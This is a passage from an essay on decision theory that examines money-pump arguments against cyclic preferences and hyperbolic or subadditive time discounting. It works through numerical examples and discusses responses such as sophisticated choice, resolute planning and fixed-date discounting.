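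The argument depends on this rule of caution. An agent that is certain it would keep the $20,000 at the last offer seems to have no reason to fear the $4,990. Gustafsson replies that the rule follows from principles that don't refer to what the agent expects to do. One of these principles is that only the options still available matter, so the argument gives an agent with a fixed plan no independent reason to abandon that plan.

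### Quasitransitive preferences

An agent with quasitransitive preferences has no strict preference cycles. If it trades only when it strictly prefers the new option, it can't lose, because strict preference is transitive and so each trade leaves it with something better than its first holding. It can lose only if it also accepts trades between options it doesn't rank.

The bargainer who ignores one-day delays might lose money through a series of trades. It could exchange $10 today for $10 tomorrow, and then for $10 the day after, since it is indifferent each time. If a two-day wait bothers it enough, it would then strictly prefer $9.98 today to the $10 in two days. Making that last trade would leave it two cents worse off, but it could have refused either of the first two exchanges.

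One of Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity turns this possible loss into a forced one. It assumes that an agent who is indifferent between two options will prefer one if the other is made slightly worse. The bargainer then has a strict cycle, like the earlier one with $10, $10.01 and $10.02.

Gustafsson concedes that the assumption is a special case of transitivity, so using it to defend transitivity is partly circular. But anyone who accepts Ok and Masatlioglu's axioms is already committed to the assumption for dated rewards, because the worsened option arrives on the same date as the original, and axiom A3 requires transitivity whenever two of three rewards share a date.

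An agent that ignores small differences in money as well as in time violates the assumption. Manzini and Mariotti's agent does so if it uses only the first stage of its procedure, in which it prefers one reward to another only when the first is worth more by at least some threshold amount. If the threshold is 50 cents, the agent might trade $10 for $9.60 and then the $9.60 for $9.20, all due on the same date. Each trade loses only 40 cents, but the agent strictly prefers the original $10 to the $9.20. Again, it could have refused both trades.

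Gustafsson suggests that if indifference survives small reductions in a prize, the four-offer pump will work on it as it does on preferential gaps. It doesn't work on this agent, though. The pump needs an agent that

- prefers $20,000 to $19,900, and $5,000 to $4,990,
- but can't rank $20,000 against $4,990, or $5,000 against $19,900.

As before, we can picture each reward as an interval, where the agent prefers one reward to another if the first reward's interval lies entirely above the second's. The interval for $20,000 overlaps the one for $4,990, so it starts below the one for $5,000. The interval for $5,000 overlaps the one for $19,900, so it starts below the one for $20,000. Both can't be true, so no agent with preferences of this form can have the pattern that the pump requires, whether its threshold is fixed or varies between options.

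Gustafsson derives the pattern from a further principle: if a gap between two options remains after a worsening of one, it should also remain after some worsening of the other. An agent with a threshold violates this principle. We could call the agent irrational for violating it, but that judgment would rest on the principle, since the pump doesn't exploit the agent.

A second argument for transitivity uses gambles instead of small reductions in prizes. Suppose each of three tickets pays the bargainer $10 on one of the following dates, depending on which of three equally likely events occurs.

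| Ticket | First event | Second event | Third event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | today | day after tomorrow | tomorrow |
| 2 | day after tomorrow | tomorrow | today |
| 3 | tomorrow | today | day after tomorrow |

Ticket 1 is better than ticket 2 in the first event and equally good in the other two. Likewise, ticket 2 is better than ticket 3 only in the third event, ticket 3 is better than ticket 1 only in the second, and both pairs are equally good otherwise. An agent that compares the tickets event by event therefore prefers them in a strict cycle, which a trader can exploit. But every ticket gives the same one-in-three chance of each date, so an agent that cares only about those chances is indifferent between the tickets and has no cycle. That agent has to reject the rule of comparing gambles event by event, which Gustafsson treats as a requirement of rationality.

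### Offering every trade at once

Another response to the foresight objection is to make all the offers at once, so the agent has no later choices to predict. Levy, in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, argues that this doesn't help, because parallel objections apply to simultaneous offers. Whether the offers come in sequence or all at once, an agent may be able to avoid exploitation without correcting whatever is irrational in its preferences.

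Dated contracts show one way to avoid the money pump. Suppose the trader gives the agent a form listing three exchanges, on the same dates as before: $100 for $145, $145 for $120, and $120 for $99. The agent can sign for as many as it likes, in that order. It can see from the form that signing for all three would exchange $100 for $99, so it has reason to leave at least one unsigned.

A defender of the pump could reply that the agent then acts against one of its own preferences. If it stops at the $120, for example, it turns down the $99, which it prefers. But the form offers four contracts, and a preference between two of them need not settle the choice among all four. Rabinowicz calls a cycle *benign* if the agent can still make a reasonable choice from all the options in it, and *vicious* if it can't.

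Gustafsson discusses a rule that would make this cycle harmless. It excludes an option only if the agent prefers some other available option both to it and to everything it is preferred to. On the trader's form, the rule excludes only the $99, so an agent that follows it can choose any of the other three contracts and pay nothing. The rule doesn't stop the pump that charges at the first offer, because there the agent decides on one exchange at a time and can't bind itself to a choice from the whole list.

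### Whether a cycle can be rational

Rabinowicz accepts that a trader can exploit cyclic preferences but doubts that this proves them irrational, since an agent may have good reasons for preferences that cost it money. He compares the agent to a married couple with shared property. Suppose the wife prefers B to A and A to C, while the husband prefers C to B. A trader can move the couple from C to A to B and back to C, charging for each exchange, by dealing with whichever spouse wants it. The couple loses money although neither spouse has cyclic preferences or chooses irrationally. Perhaps the same is true of one person at different times.

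The comparison with the spouses is weaker for an agent with a stable cycle. The spouses lose money because they disagree, but the subadditive discounter has the same preferences throughout the trading. Gustafsson makes this point against a similar argument, and adds that an agent that always wants the same things should have no trouble coordinating with itself. Rabinowicz acknowledges the difference but still holds that rationality applies to decisions one at a time, and that self-control over time is desirable but not rationally required.

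*Rational Intransitive Preferences* (Baumann 2022) defends the cycles themselves. In Baumann's example, Fred can buy pizza for $2, spaghetti for $4 or saltimbocca, a veal dish, for $6. An extra $2 hardly matters to him, so he prefers the spaghetti to the pizza and the saltimbocca to the spaghetti. But an extra $4 matters a lot, so he prefers the pizza to the saltimbocca. Baumann illustrates these preferences by adding up the differences in taste and cost.

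| Change | Taste | Cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pizza to spaghetti | +0.3 | −0.001 | +0.299 |
| Spaghetti to saltimbocca | +0.3 | −0.001 | +0.299 |
| Saltimbocca to pizza | −0.6 | +0.799 | +0.199 |

Every change is an improvement, so Fred's preferences form a cycle. Baumann argues that they are reasonable because they come from two ordinary facts: Fred cares about more than one thing, and doubling a cost difference can more than double how much it matters.

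Cycles over dated rewards have the same structure. In Ok and Masatlioglu's model, an agent also adds a difference in prizes to a difference in dates, and the cycle arises because a long wait doesn't carry the same weight as the shorter waits that make it up, added together. If Baumann is right about Fred, someone who ignores a one-week wait but minds a two-week wait can be rational too.

Baumann's first reply to the money pump is that a rational person would refuse to trade once they realised what was happening. This reply works against the standard pump but not against the list that starts with $89.10, where the agent pays because it foresees what would happen if it refused.

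Another reply is that intransitive indifference is widely accepted even though it is just as easy to exploit. But an agent who is indifferent between two options can refuse to trade one for the other without acting against any preference. The comparison is fair only for agents who notice every small difference in money, because their intransitive indifference implies a cycle of strict preferences.

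Baumann also argues that the money pump argument begs the question by assuming that people can always avoid intransitive preferences. If Fred's situation makes his cycle unavoidable, any irrationality in being pumped is blameless. The trader could still take his money, though.

A cycle over dated rewards also seems avoidable. The subadditive discounter could use the same two factors to discount every payment back to a single date, which would remove the cycle. This method does not compare options in pairs, which Baumann holds is the only way we can value them. The discounter would give up only its preference for the $120 over the $145. A trader could then no longer take it through a cycle of trades in one afternoon, although its preferences might still reverse as time passed.

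## How transitive non-exponential discounters can be exploited

A hyperbolic discounter that measures delay from the current date has no preference cycles, but a trader can still profit by waiting for one of its preferences to reverse. The trader charges the discounter to switch from one reward to another, then charges it again to switch back after the reversal.

### A pump that works by waiting

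Suppose an agent discounts by D(t) = 1/(1 + t), where t is the delay in weeks, and holds a contract that pays $100 in week 4. A trader has a contract that pays $150 in week 5. The table shows what each contract is worth to the agent in two different weeks.

| Week of evaluation | $100 in week 4 | $150 in week 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Week 0 | $100/5 = $20 | $150/6 = $25 |
| Week 4 | $100 | $150/2 = $75 |

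The trader charges $5 for each swap and takes the fee out of the new prize. In week 0, the agent swaps the $100 due in week 4 for $145 due in week 5, which it values at about $24. In week 4, it values the $145 at $72.50 and swaps it for $95 immediately. The agent ends up with $95 in week 4 instead of $100. It loses only $5 despite paying two fees, because the first fee came out of a prize that it later gave back.

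The trader could take much more. In week 0, the agent would trade the $100 for anything above $120 in week 5, and in week 4 it would trade that $120 for anything above $60. A more distant reward makes the loss larger. In week 0, the agent would trade the $100 for a little over $2,100 in week 104, and in week 4 it would trade that later payment for $21.

The trader can take only a limited amount from this agent, however. The agent's contract has a present value of $20 in week 0. Every swap the agent accepts increases the present value of what it holds, and so does the passing of time, because the reward gets closer. The agent must therefore have more than $20 left in week 4. A trader who repeats a circuit with the subadditive discounter faces no such limit.

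An agent that foresaw the second swap would refuse the first, but *Rationality and Future Discounting* (Ahmed 2018) describes a pump that works even on an agent with foresight. In its example, Alice expects 60 units of well-being on Wednesday and 60 on Thursday. On Monday, she values one Thursday unit as much as 0.8 Wednesday units, but on Tuesday she will value it only as much as 0.2 Wednesday units.

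- On Monday, a trader offers her 30 more units on Thursday for 20 of her units on Wednesday. She accepts, because the 30 units are worth 24 to her. She now expects 40 units on Wednesday and 90 on Thursday.
- On Tuesday, the trader offers her 10 more units on Wednesday for 40 of her units on Thursday. She accepts, because the 40 units are now worth only 8 to her.

Alice ends up with 50 units on each day, so she is worse off on both. Foresight doesn't help, because the second offer comes whether or not she accepts the first, and she will accept it either way. On Monday, she is therefore choosing between 50 units on each day, which she values at 90, and 70 units followed by 20, which she values at 86, so she accepts the first trade. The trader could profit even after announcing both offers in advance.

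### The assumption behind Strotz's theorem

Strotz proved in 1955 that only an exponential discount function guarantees that a person who keeps re-evaluating a plan will still want to carry it out.

In week a, an agent compares dated rewards due in weeks s and t using the ratio D(t − a)/D(s − a). For its ranking never to change, whatever the prizes, this ratio must be the same in every week a. Each one-week wait must then reduce a reward's value by the same factor, however far off the wait is, so D(t) = δ^t. The agent with D(t) = 1/(1 + t) violates this condition. In week 0, it applies a factor of 5/6 to the wait from week 4 to week 5, but in week 4 it applies a factor of 1/2 to the same wait.

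This proof assumes time invariance, one of the three conditions Halevy distinguishes. Without it, an agent whose preferences aren't stationary need not reverse any of them. *A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality* gives the example of someone who prefers $100 now to $120 in a week, but also prefers $120 in a year and a week to $100 in a year. They can't be exploited this way as long as they still prefer to wait when the year is up.

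Non-stationary preferences can also be coherent on any one day. Wheeler (2025), in *Function-coherent gambles*, proposes axioms for which gambles an agent should accept, including that it must never accept one that loses in every state of the world. Wheeler shows that hyperbolic and quasi-hyperbolic discounters can satisfy these axioms at each delay. The axioms apply to one delay at a time, so they don't rule out a money pump whose trades take place on different dates.

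Real people often violate time invariance. Webb (2026), in *Separating Discounting from Changing Utility*, notes that Halevy's data reject it except when stakes were low. Callender cites a 2017 field experiment in rural Nigeria by Janssens, Kramer and Swart, who asked people on two occasions to choose between smaller, earlier payments and larger, later ones. They found that 43.4% of people were time inconsistent, but only about half of these also violated stationarity. More people violated time invariance than violated either of the other two conditions.

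People in the experiment who were time inconsistent despite having stationary preferences tended to be short of cash after an unexpected fall in income. To exploit them, a trader would have had to predict that fall as well as learn how they discounted.

### Cycles or reversals

Any time-invariant agent in Ok and Masatlioglu's class that isn't an exponential discounter must have preference cycles or reversals. The following derivation combines their results with Halevy's. Suppose a time-invariant agent in the class has neither cycles nor reversals.

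1. Every intransitive agent in the class has a cycle for some prizes. This agent has no cycles, so its preferences are transitive and it has a discount function D.
2. It has no reversals, so it is time consistent. Together with time invariance, this makes its preferences stationary.
3. An agent with a discount function and stationary preferences is an exponential discounter. As Chambers, Echenique and Miller (2021), in *Decreasing Impatience*, explain, stationarity means that the ratio D(t + 1)/D(t) is constant.

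The table shows how this applies to four time-invariant agents.

| Agent | Cycles on one day | Reversals over time |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential discounter | No | No |
| Hyperbolic discounter | No | Yes |
| Subadditive discounter with factors of 0.8 and 0.72 | Yes | No |
| Agent fitting Scholten and Read's formula | Yes | Yes |

The subadditive discounter's factors depend only on the wait between two rewards, which doesn't get shorter as time passes. Its preferences therefore never reverse, but they form a cycle.

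Scholten and Read's formula, with the values they estimated, describes an agent with both problems. The agent discounts a reward by 13.6% for a one-week wait that begins now but by only 8.5% for one that begins next week, so its preferences aren't stationary and some of them will reverse. Those two discounts combine to 20.9%, but the agent discounts by 23.5% when the same two weeks are a single wait, so its preferences also form a superadditive cycle.

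The dilemma depends on agents in the class noticing every difference between two payments on the same date. Suppose instead that an agent discounts exponentially but prefers one reward to another only when its discounted value is more than 10% higher. The agent's strict preferences are transitive and don't change when both rewards are delayed or the evaluation date moves. It therefore has no cycles or reversals, yet it doesn't rank rewards as an exponential discounter would. Like other agents with quasitransitive preferences, it can lose only by accepting trades between rewards that it doesn't rank.

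### Discounting from a fixed date

An agent that notices every difference can still avoid both cycles and reversals by giving up time invariance. With fixed-date discounting, it discounts each reward by the time between one fixed date and the reward, whatever the current date is. If the agent with D(t) = 1/(1 + t) always measures from week 0, it values $100 in week 4 at $20 and $150 in week 5 at $25, even when week 4 arrives. It therefore keeps the $145 contract and refuses the $95.

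No other series of swaps between dated rewards can exploit this agent either. Its utility function, x × D(t), never changes, so every swap it strictly prefers leaves it with a reward of higher utility. Exponential discounters have the same protection, so the threat of exploitation gives no reason to prefer exponential discounting to fixed-date discounting.

Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter proved a more general result about artificial agents in *Time Consistent Discounting* (2011). Their agent adds up discounted rewards over time and may use a different list of weights at every age. Let d(k, t) be the weight that it gives at time k to a reward at time t. The agent's discounting is time consistent if and only if, for each k, there is a positive number α(k) such that

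d(k, t) = α(k) × d(1, t) for every t from k onwards.

In other words, the agent may rescale all its original weights as it gets older, which doesn't affect its choices, but it can't change their proportions. Fixed-date discounting meets this condition with any discount function. If the weights must also depend only on the delay t − k, only exponential discounting meets it.

The drawback of fixed-date discounting is that an agent's patience depends on the calendar. In week 0, the agent that measures from week 0 demands $200 a week later in place of $100 immediately. In week 4 it demands $120, and in week 99 only $101. Another agent with the same discount function but a different fixed date would demand different amounts on the same day.

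Ahmed finds this unsatisfactory. If Alice discounts this way, she cares less on 1 January 2016 about what happens to her nine days later than she does on 1 June 2017 about what happens nine days after that. He asks why the time she has already lived should affect how much she cares about her future.

Sometimes an agent has a good reason to discount hyperbolically. In a 1998 model by Sozou, which Ahmed discusses, an agent discounts a reward by its chance of surviving to collect it, but doesn't know how dangerous its environment is. This uncertainty gives it a hyperbolic discount function. For example, if the agent's beliefs about its death rate follow an exponential distribution with a mean of one per week, its chance of surviving t weeks is 1/(1 + t).

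Sozou concluded that such an agent would reverse its preferences. Ahmed points out that it wouldn't, because every week it survives is evidence that the danger is low. In week 0, its chance of surviving the next week is 1/2. If it is still alive in week 4, that chance has risen to 5/6, the same factor that fixed-date discounting from week 0 gives. The fixed date isn't arbitrary, since it is when the agent first faced the danger. But the agent is discounting for risk, so the example doesn't justify caring less about later rewards that are certain.

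### Callender's case for exponential discounting

The threat of exploitation doesn't rule out fixed-date discounting, so a defender of exponential discounting needs a separate argument for time invariance. Callender gives one, and considers the result the best available case for treating exponential discounting as a standard of rationality.

1. Preferences should be time consistent, because otherwise other people could exploit them.
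2. Preferences should be time invariant, because a calendar date is not in itself a reason to value anything more or less.
3. So preferences should be stationary. Given the usual axioms for a utility function, stationary preferences are exponential.

The case needs both premises because stationarity has little appeal on its own. Someone might prefer eating fish, then vegetables, then fish on three successive days to vegetables, then fish, then vegetables. If we add a fish dinner at the start of both sequences, this person might prefer the second, because they don't like fish two days in a row. Callender sees nothing irrational in this.

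The second premise draws on philosophers such as Henry Sidgwick and John Rawls, who held that an event's location in time is no reason to care more or less about it. In its full form, this principle forbids all discounting of well-being, even exponential. But *A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality* distinguishes an event's position relative to the present from its position on a calendar. Callender's second premise requires neutrality only about calendar position.

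Callender ultimately rejects the argument. One objection is that exploitability is weak evidence of irrationality. A trader can exploit a hyperbolic discounter only by knowing that the discounter will change their mind and at what prices, and most of us rarely meet such a trader. The discounter may also differ too little from an exponential one for the difference to matter. Callender compares discount factors of 1, 0.5 and 0.25 for three successive periods with factors of 1, 0.5 and 0.24. A trader could take at most 4% of a reward from an agent with the second set of factors, by giving the agent $48 in period 1 in exchange for $100 in period 2, and then $96 in period 2 in exchange for the $48.

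But a business can profit from reversals without studying each customer. Ahmed gives the example of annual gym memberships, which many people pay for and then rarely use. The gym only needs to know that enough members will exercise less than they planned. This behavior is not conclusive evidence of hyperbolic discounting, because the economists who studied these memberships suggested that people may instead be overconfident about how often they will go.

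Callender's other objection to the first premise is that people's tastes, information and values change. We would find it strange rather than rational for someone to buy a bright orange car because they wanted one ten years ago. One response is to require consistency only in a person's most basic preferences. For example, someone who used to prefer coffee ice cream and now prefers chocolate may always have wanted whichever flavour they would enjoy most. Callender replies that this makes the requirement untestable, because we can always describe a change of mind so that some deeper preference stays the same.

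This objection doesn't help the agent that exchanged $100 for $95. The agent learned nothing between week 0 and week 4, and its taste for money didn't change. It could have calculated in week 0 exactly when its preference would reverse.

Webb shows how to separate discounting from changes in taste. Webb's decision maker uses the same discount factors at every date but may rank outcomes differently at each one, like a government department whose ministers change. We compare two time intervals by asking in which one the decision maker would rather replace a bad outcome with a good one. *Time-tradeoff consistency* requires that if two intervals matter equally today, they still matter equally when the decision maker considers them again later.

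*Time-tradeoff invariance* requires the same when the decision date and both intervals move forward together. Webb proves that, given some basic axioms, a decision maker meets both conditions if and only if they discount at a constant rate. A person can therefore discount exponentially even if their tastes change over their lifetime.

Webb applies this to public policy. US government agencies discount at a constant 2% a year. The UK government uses 3.5% for delays of up to 30 years, 3% for delays of 31 to 75 years, and 2.5% after that, and these declining rates violate time-tradeoff consistency. Suppose the UK government must choose between benefits of £100 million in year 40 and £103.2 million in year 41, and applies each rate only to the years in that rate's range. Today it would choose to wait, because the extra 3.2% exceeds the 3% rate for year 41. If it reconsidered in twenty years,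 the rate for that same year would be 3.5%, and it would choose the £100 million.

But Webb's result doesn't restore the argument from exploitation. Suppose an exponential discounter is due a tub of chocolate ice cream next month. Today she would rather receive coffee ice cream, but next week she will prefer chocolate. A trader could charge her to swap the chocolate for coffee today, then charge her again to swap it back next week. So anyone who allows tastes to change can't condemn changes in impatience on the grounds of exploitability alone.

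Callender also objects to the second premise, because a date matters to us for what will have happened by then. An 80-year-old has less reason than a 40-year-old to buy a roof that lasts fifty years. A defender of the premise would say that this preference is about age, and that dates do not matter once we set such things aside. Callender accepts the distinction in principle but argues that a world in which time passes without ageing or death is too unlike ours to guide our choices. If we instead move everything forward a year, including people's ages, we have only renamed the years, so time invariance is plausible but trivial.

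This is a reasonable defence of people whose patience changes with their circumstances. It is a weaker defence of the agent that demands $200 to wait a week in week 0 and $101 in week 99, because that agent's circumstances may not have changed in between.

Callender concedes that exponential discounting is the right standard in some cases, such as setting an alarm clock for work, because your tastes and circumstances will hardly change overnight. But Callender suspects such cases are rare. Psychologists would also have to control for every other change in a person's life before they could call their discounting irrational.

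### Discounting by personal identity

Derek Parfit offered a reason to discount the future that doesn't depend on risk. He argued that your special concern for your future self rests partly on your direct psychological connections to that self, such as shared memories, beliefs and character traits. You will share fewer of these with yourself in thirty years than with yourself tomorrow, so it can be rational to care less about the more distant self.

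Ahmed argues that this reasoning leads to exploitable preferences. In Ahmed's model, each connection has a constant chance of breaking, but some kinds last longer than others. Suppose half of Alice's connections are memories, of which she loses 50% a day, and half are character traits, of which she loses 20% a day. These rates are unrealistically fast to make the pattern easy to see.

| Days ahead | Memories left | Traits left | All connections left |
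|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 40% | 65% |
| 2 | 12.5% | 32% | 44.5% |
| 3 | 6.25% | 25.6% | 31.9% |

All the percentages are shares of Alice's original connections. If she discounts her well-being by the share that remains, a delay from day 1 to day 2 multiplies its value by 0.68, and a delay from day 2 to day 3 multiplies it by 0.72. The second delay reduces the value less because the short-lived connections go first, so long-lived ones make up a growing share of the rest. Ahmed compares this to a mixture of polonium and uranium, which loses atoms quickly at first and then slowly, once most of the polonium has decayed.

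Alice's preferences therefore aren't stationary. If she discounts the same way every day, she is time invariant and will reverse some of them. With these figures, a trader could take up to about 4% of a reward due in two days by swapping it for one due in three days and swapping it back tomorrow.

Parfit also thought that psychological continuity mattered. Two stages of a person are continuous if a chain of strong connections links them, even if they share few memories or traits. Continuity doesn't weaken with time, so giving it a fixed weight is like adding a connection that never breaks. This gives Alice another mixture of different decay rates, and Ahmed proves that any such mixture leads to the same problem. She could instead discount by the chance that continuity will end. Her discounting might then be exponential, but she would have no reason to discount when she is certain to survive.

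A defender of Parfit might object that nobody knows how quickly their memories and traits will disappear. Someone who guessed that their connections would decline at a constant overall rate would discount exponentially. Ahmed replies that Parfit's account concerns how people ought to discount, so it should also apply to people who know the rates. Even without exact figures, Alice can work out that her connections will disappear more slowly in the distant future if she knows that character traits usually outlast everyday memories.

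Fixed-date discounting would protect Alice, but it doesn't fit Parfit's reasons for discounting. At 50, she would have to weigh her future by its connections to the person she was at, say, 20, rather than to the person she is now. Ahmed makes the related point that Alice's connections to her near future might be equally strong at two different dates, in which case Parfit's view gives her no reason to be more patient at the later one.

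Alice might also escape exploitation by combining the two kinds of connection differently. Chambers and colleagues show that, of the ways to combine several discount functions into one, only the geometric mean satisfies a form of time consistency and some standard axioms. The geometric mean of exponential discount functions is also exponential. If Alice took the geometric mean of the survival rates of her memories and traits, she would apply a factor of √(0.5 × 0.8), or about 0.63, to every day of delay, and nobody could exploit her.

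But Parfit justified discounting by how strongly a person is connected to their later self, which the geometric mean doesn't measure. After ten days, Alice would still have about 5.4% of her connections, nearly all of them traits, but would give her well-being on that day a weight of only 1%.

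## Ways to avoid exploitation, and what they cost

Alice could protect herself by changing how she discounts, but she would have to give up her reasons for discounting as she does. An agent can also keep its preferences but act on them differently, by predicting its later choices, keeping to a plan or refusing certain trades. Each method requires the agent to give something up, and one that works against preference reversals may do little against cyclic preferences.

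### A game between earlier and later selves

A sophisticated agent treats its later selves as other people whose choices it can predict but not control. Ok and Masatlioglu model this as a game. At date 0, the agent can take a prize and stop, or wait. If it waits, its date-1 self can take the prize then on offer or wait again, and so on. Every self has the same preferences and counts delays from its own date. A choice is *time consistent* if it results from strategies that no self would want to change, whatever date the game has reached.

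One of their examples is about when to cut down a growing tree. The timber has a utility of 1 at date 0, 5 at date 1, 7 at date 2 and 8 at date 3, and never rises above 8.4 after that. Waiting one period subtracts 0.5, and any longer wait subtracts 4. If these penalties depend only on the length of the wait, the agent prefers cutting at date 3 to date 2, date 2 to date 1, and date 1 to date 3. Despite this cycle, it can still work out what it will do.

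1. At date 3 it would cut, because waiting would bring at most 8.4 − 0.5 = 7.9.
2. At date 2 it would wait, because 8 − 0.5 = 7.5 is more than 7.
3. At date 1, waiting would therefore mean cutting at date 3, which is worth only 8 − 4 = 4. It would cut and get 5.
4. At date 0 it waits, because 5 − 0.5 = 4.5 is more than 1.

The agent cuts the tree at date 1. (Ok and Masatlioglu say date 2, but their numbers imply date 1.) At date 1 it would rather cut at date 2, which is worth 6.5 to it, but it knows its date-2 self would wait. It can't have the date it wants, even though it never changes its mind about any two dates.

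Ok and Masatlioglu prove that a time-consistent choice always exists in problems of this kind, even if preferences are intransitive and there is no last date to reason back from. If there are several such choices, the agent at date 0 is indifferent between them. The cycle does no harm because each self compares only the prize it can take now with the one it will get if it waits. The proof requires that the prizes neither grow without limit nor shrink to nothing, that some delay matters to the agent, and that never taking a prize is the worst outcome.

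Sophistication can also hide intransitivity from an observer. Ok and Masatlioglu consider two people with the same preferences who take turns proposing how to divide a cake. If utility is logarithmic, the first proposer gets a share of 1/(1 + δ), where δ is the discount factor for one period. Suppose the two are subadditive discounters, with factors of 0.8 for eight months and 0.72 for sixteen, and their offers are eight months apart. The first proposer gets 1/1.8, or about 56%, and the second accepts at once. The sixteen-month factor has no effect, so two exponential discounters with an eight-month factor of 0.8 would reach the same agreement.

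Like the rest of the model, the theorem covers only single, certain prizes. In these problems the agent never ends up with less than it could have had earlier, because each self waits only for a prize at least as large. A trader who sells contracts for later payment creates a different game. The published list got $10.90 out of the subadditive discounter because the agent predicted its own choices correctly.

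### Refusing a gain, or paying for a lock

Sophistication does better against some reversals. When the trader offers the hyperbolic discounter $145 in week 5 for its $100 due in week 4, the agent foresees that in week 4 it would exchange the $145 for $95. In week 0 it values that $95 at only $19, compared with $20 for the $100, so it refuses the first swap. The trader gets nothing, but the agent has turned down a contract that it values 21% more than the one it keeps.

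The agent could accept the offer if it had a way to stop itself from swapping back. In week 0, it would take anything above $120 in week 5, so it would give up almost $25 of the $145 for a contract it couldn't exchange. The seller of that contract could make more than the $5 the agent lost in the original pump.

In week 0 the agent considers this a good deal. In week 4 it may hold a locked claim to $121 that it values at $60.50, when it could have had $100 in cash. Whether the lock protected it depends on which week's valuation we use. The lock also has to cover more than swaps with one trader, because the agent would undo its commitment if it borrowed $95 in week 4 and promised the $145 as repayment.

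A lock is more useful when the trader will make the second offer whether or not the agent accepts the first. Ahmed's Alice expects to end up with 50 units of well-being on each of Wednesday and Thursday, which on Monday she values at 90. If a lock made her refuse Tuesday's offer, she would accept Monday's and get 40 units on Wednesday and 90 on Thursday, which on Monday she values at 112. She would therefore give up as many as 22 Wednesday units on Monday to have the lock.

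An agent with cyclic preferences may gain much less. Suppose the subadditive discounter holds $100 due in one month, and a trader's list of offers will lead it to accept $99 on the same date instead. The agent would pay up to a dollar to lock in its $100 contract. If the trader sells the lock and charges nearly a dollar for it, the agent saves almost nothing.

### Keeping to a plan

A resolute agent doesn't have to buy a lock. The philosopher Edward McClennen, whose view Rabinowicz discusses, proposed that an agent should consider every outcome it could reach, adopt a plan that leads to an acceptable one, and carry it out. A resolute hyperbolic discounter would accept the $145 in week 0 and refuse the $95 in week 4. McClennen argued that resoluteness is a better policy than sophistication because traders can exploit sophisticated agents.

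The difficulty is explaining why the agent refuses the $95 when the time comes. McClennen answers that adopting a plan changes how the agent later evaluates its options. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson objects that having to replace one's preferences to escape exploitation suggests that something was wrong with the original ones.

Gustafsson also rejects the other explanations. If the agent prefers the $95 but refuses it, it acts irrationally, because its preferences already take into account everything it cares about. If the plan makes the agent unable to accept, adopting it is a way of using a lock, which wasn't an option in the original problem. If the agent cares about keeping to the plan for its own sake, it gives weight to a past decision whose reasons no longer apply.

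Rabinowicz is more sympathetic to resolute agents. Carrying out a plan takes a new decision at every step, so he doesn't think resoluteness adds an option to the problem. But he regards it as a form of self-control rather than a requirement of rationality. In his view, people have it to different degrees and can improve it with training.

His alternative, which he calls *wise choice*, is to consider only plans the agent expects to carry out. A hyperbolic discounter accepts the $145 if it expects to refuse the $95, and otherwise keeps the $100.

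In *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, Hedden (2012) goes further and argues that an agent's only options are the decisions it can make at the present moment. On this view, only individual decisions can be irrational, so a loss over several weeks doesn't prove that the agent was irrational at any point. This defends the agent's rationality but doesn't prevent the loss.

Resoluteness also raises the question of whose plan the agent should follow. The table shows how Alice values three plans on Monday, when a Thursday unit is worth 0.8 Wednesday units to her, and on Tuesday, when it is worth 0.2.

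| Plan | Units on Wednesday and Thursday | Value on Monday | Value on Tuesday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept both offers | 50, 50 | 90 | 60 |
| Accept only Monday's offer | 40, 90 | 112 | 58 |
| Refuse both offers | 60, 60 | 108 | 72 |

If Alice chooses the plan she likes best on Monday, she will be worse off by Tuesday's valuation than if the trader had exploited her. Refusing both offers is better than being exploited by either day's valuation. That plan is easier to defend on Tuesday, but it requires her to settle for her second choice on Monday.

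### Why a resolute hyperbolic discounter looks like a fixed-date discounter

If a hyperbolic discounter makes a plan in week 0 for every offer it might receive, and then keeps to it, it will behave exactly like a fixed-date discounter that always measures delay from week 0.

In week 0, both agents value a reward of x in week t at x × D(t), so both aim for the reachable reward with the highest value. As time passes, some rewards go out of reach, but the one they are aiming for still has the highest week-0 value of those that remain. The fixed-date discounter keeps choosing it because it still uses week-0 values, and the resolute agent does so because that was the plan. Apart from ties, they make the same choice every time.

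In week 4, for example, both agents refuse to trade their $145 contract for $95. The fixed-date discounter prefers to keep the $145, but the resolute agent refuses even though it would rather have the $95.

The resolute agent's choices therefore also depend oddly on the calendar date. In week 99 it will wait a week for $101 instead of taking $100, although by then it would want $200 for waiting. It also has to decide how to handle offers it didn't foresee. If it follows the plan it would have made in week 0, it is still a fixed-date discounter. If it follows its current preferences, a trader can exploit it with unexpected offers.

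### Choosing from the whole menu

An agent with cyclic preferences can't even choose a plan by picking the outcome it prefers to all others. Suppose the subadditive discounter can have $100 in one month, $120 in nine months or $145 in seventeen. It prefers the $100 to the $120, the $120 to the $145, and the $145 to the $100. A rule against choosing any option when the agent prefers another on the menu would rule out all three.

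If the cycle is benign in Rabinowicz's sense, the agent can still choose among the three options by a separate rule, such as discounting all three to the same date. McClennen assumed that an agent always finds at least one available option acceptable, so it always has a plan to follow resolutely.

But any such rule makes the agent's choice depend on options it doesn't take. Whichever of the three contracts it picks, it prefers one of the other two. If we remove the remaining contract, it switches to the one it prefers.

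| Choice from all three | Contract removed | New choice |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | $120 | $145 |
| $120 | $145 | $100 |
| $145 | $100 | $120 |

This gives some power to whoever writes the menu. If the agent would choose the $145 from the full list, a seller who wants it to take the $120 only has to leave out the $100.

This dependence is sometimes reasonable. The philosopher Howard Sobel suggested that knowing which options are available can change what an agent expects from each. Suppose someone prefers $145 in seventeen months over $100 in one month, and prefers the $100 over $120 in nine months. If the payer offers only the two later payments, this person might suspect that the payer is short of money and choose the $120 because it seems safer. Their pairwise choices form the same cycle, but they can sensibly take the $145 when all three payments are offered. The subadditive discounter has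 no such reason, because its discount factors don't depend on doubts about payment.

Choosing from the whole menu doesn't protect an agent that makes a fresh choice at every step. Suppose it faces the earlier series of offers, which leads from the $100 through the $145 and the $120 to the $99. At the start, it might rule out the $99 and aim for the $120, so it makes the first two trades. At the third offer, the $100 is no longer on the menu, so the agent chooses between the $120 and the $99 and takes the $99. To avoid the loss, it also has to be resolute, which here means keeping to its plan of stopping at the $120.

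### Refusing what is worse than something already turned down

A simpler policy, which needs no plan, is never to accept an option worse than one the agent has already turned down. Any contract the agent has traded away counts as turned down.

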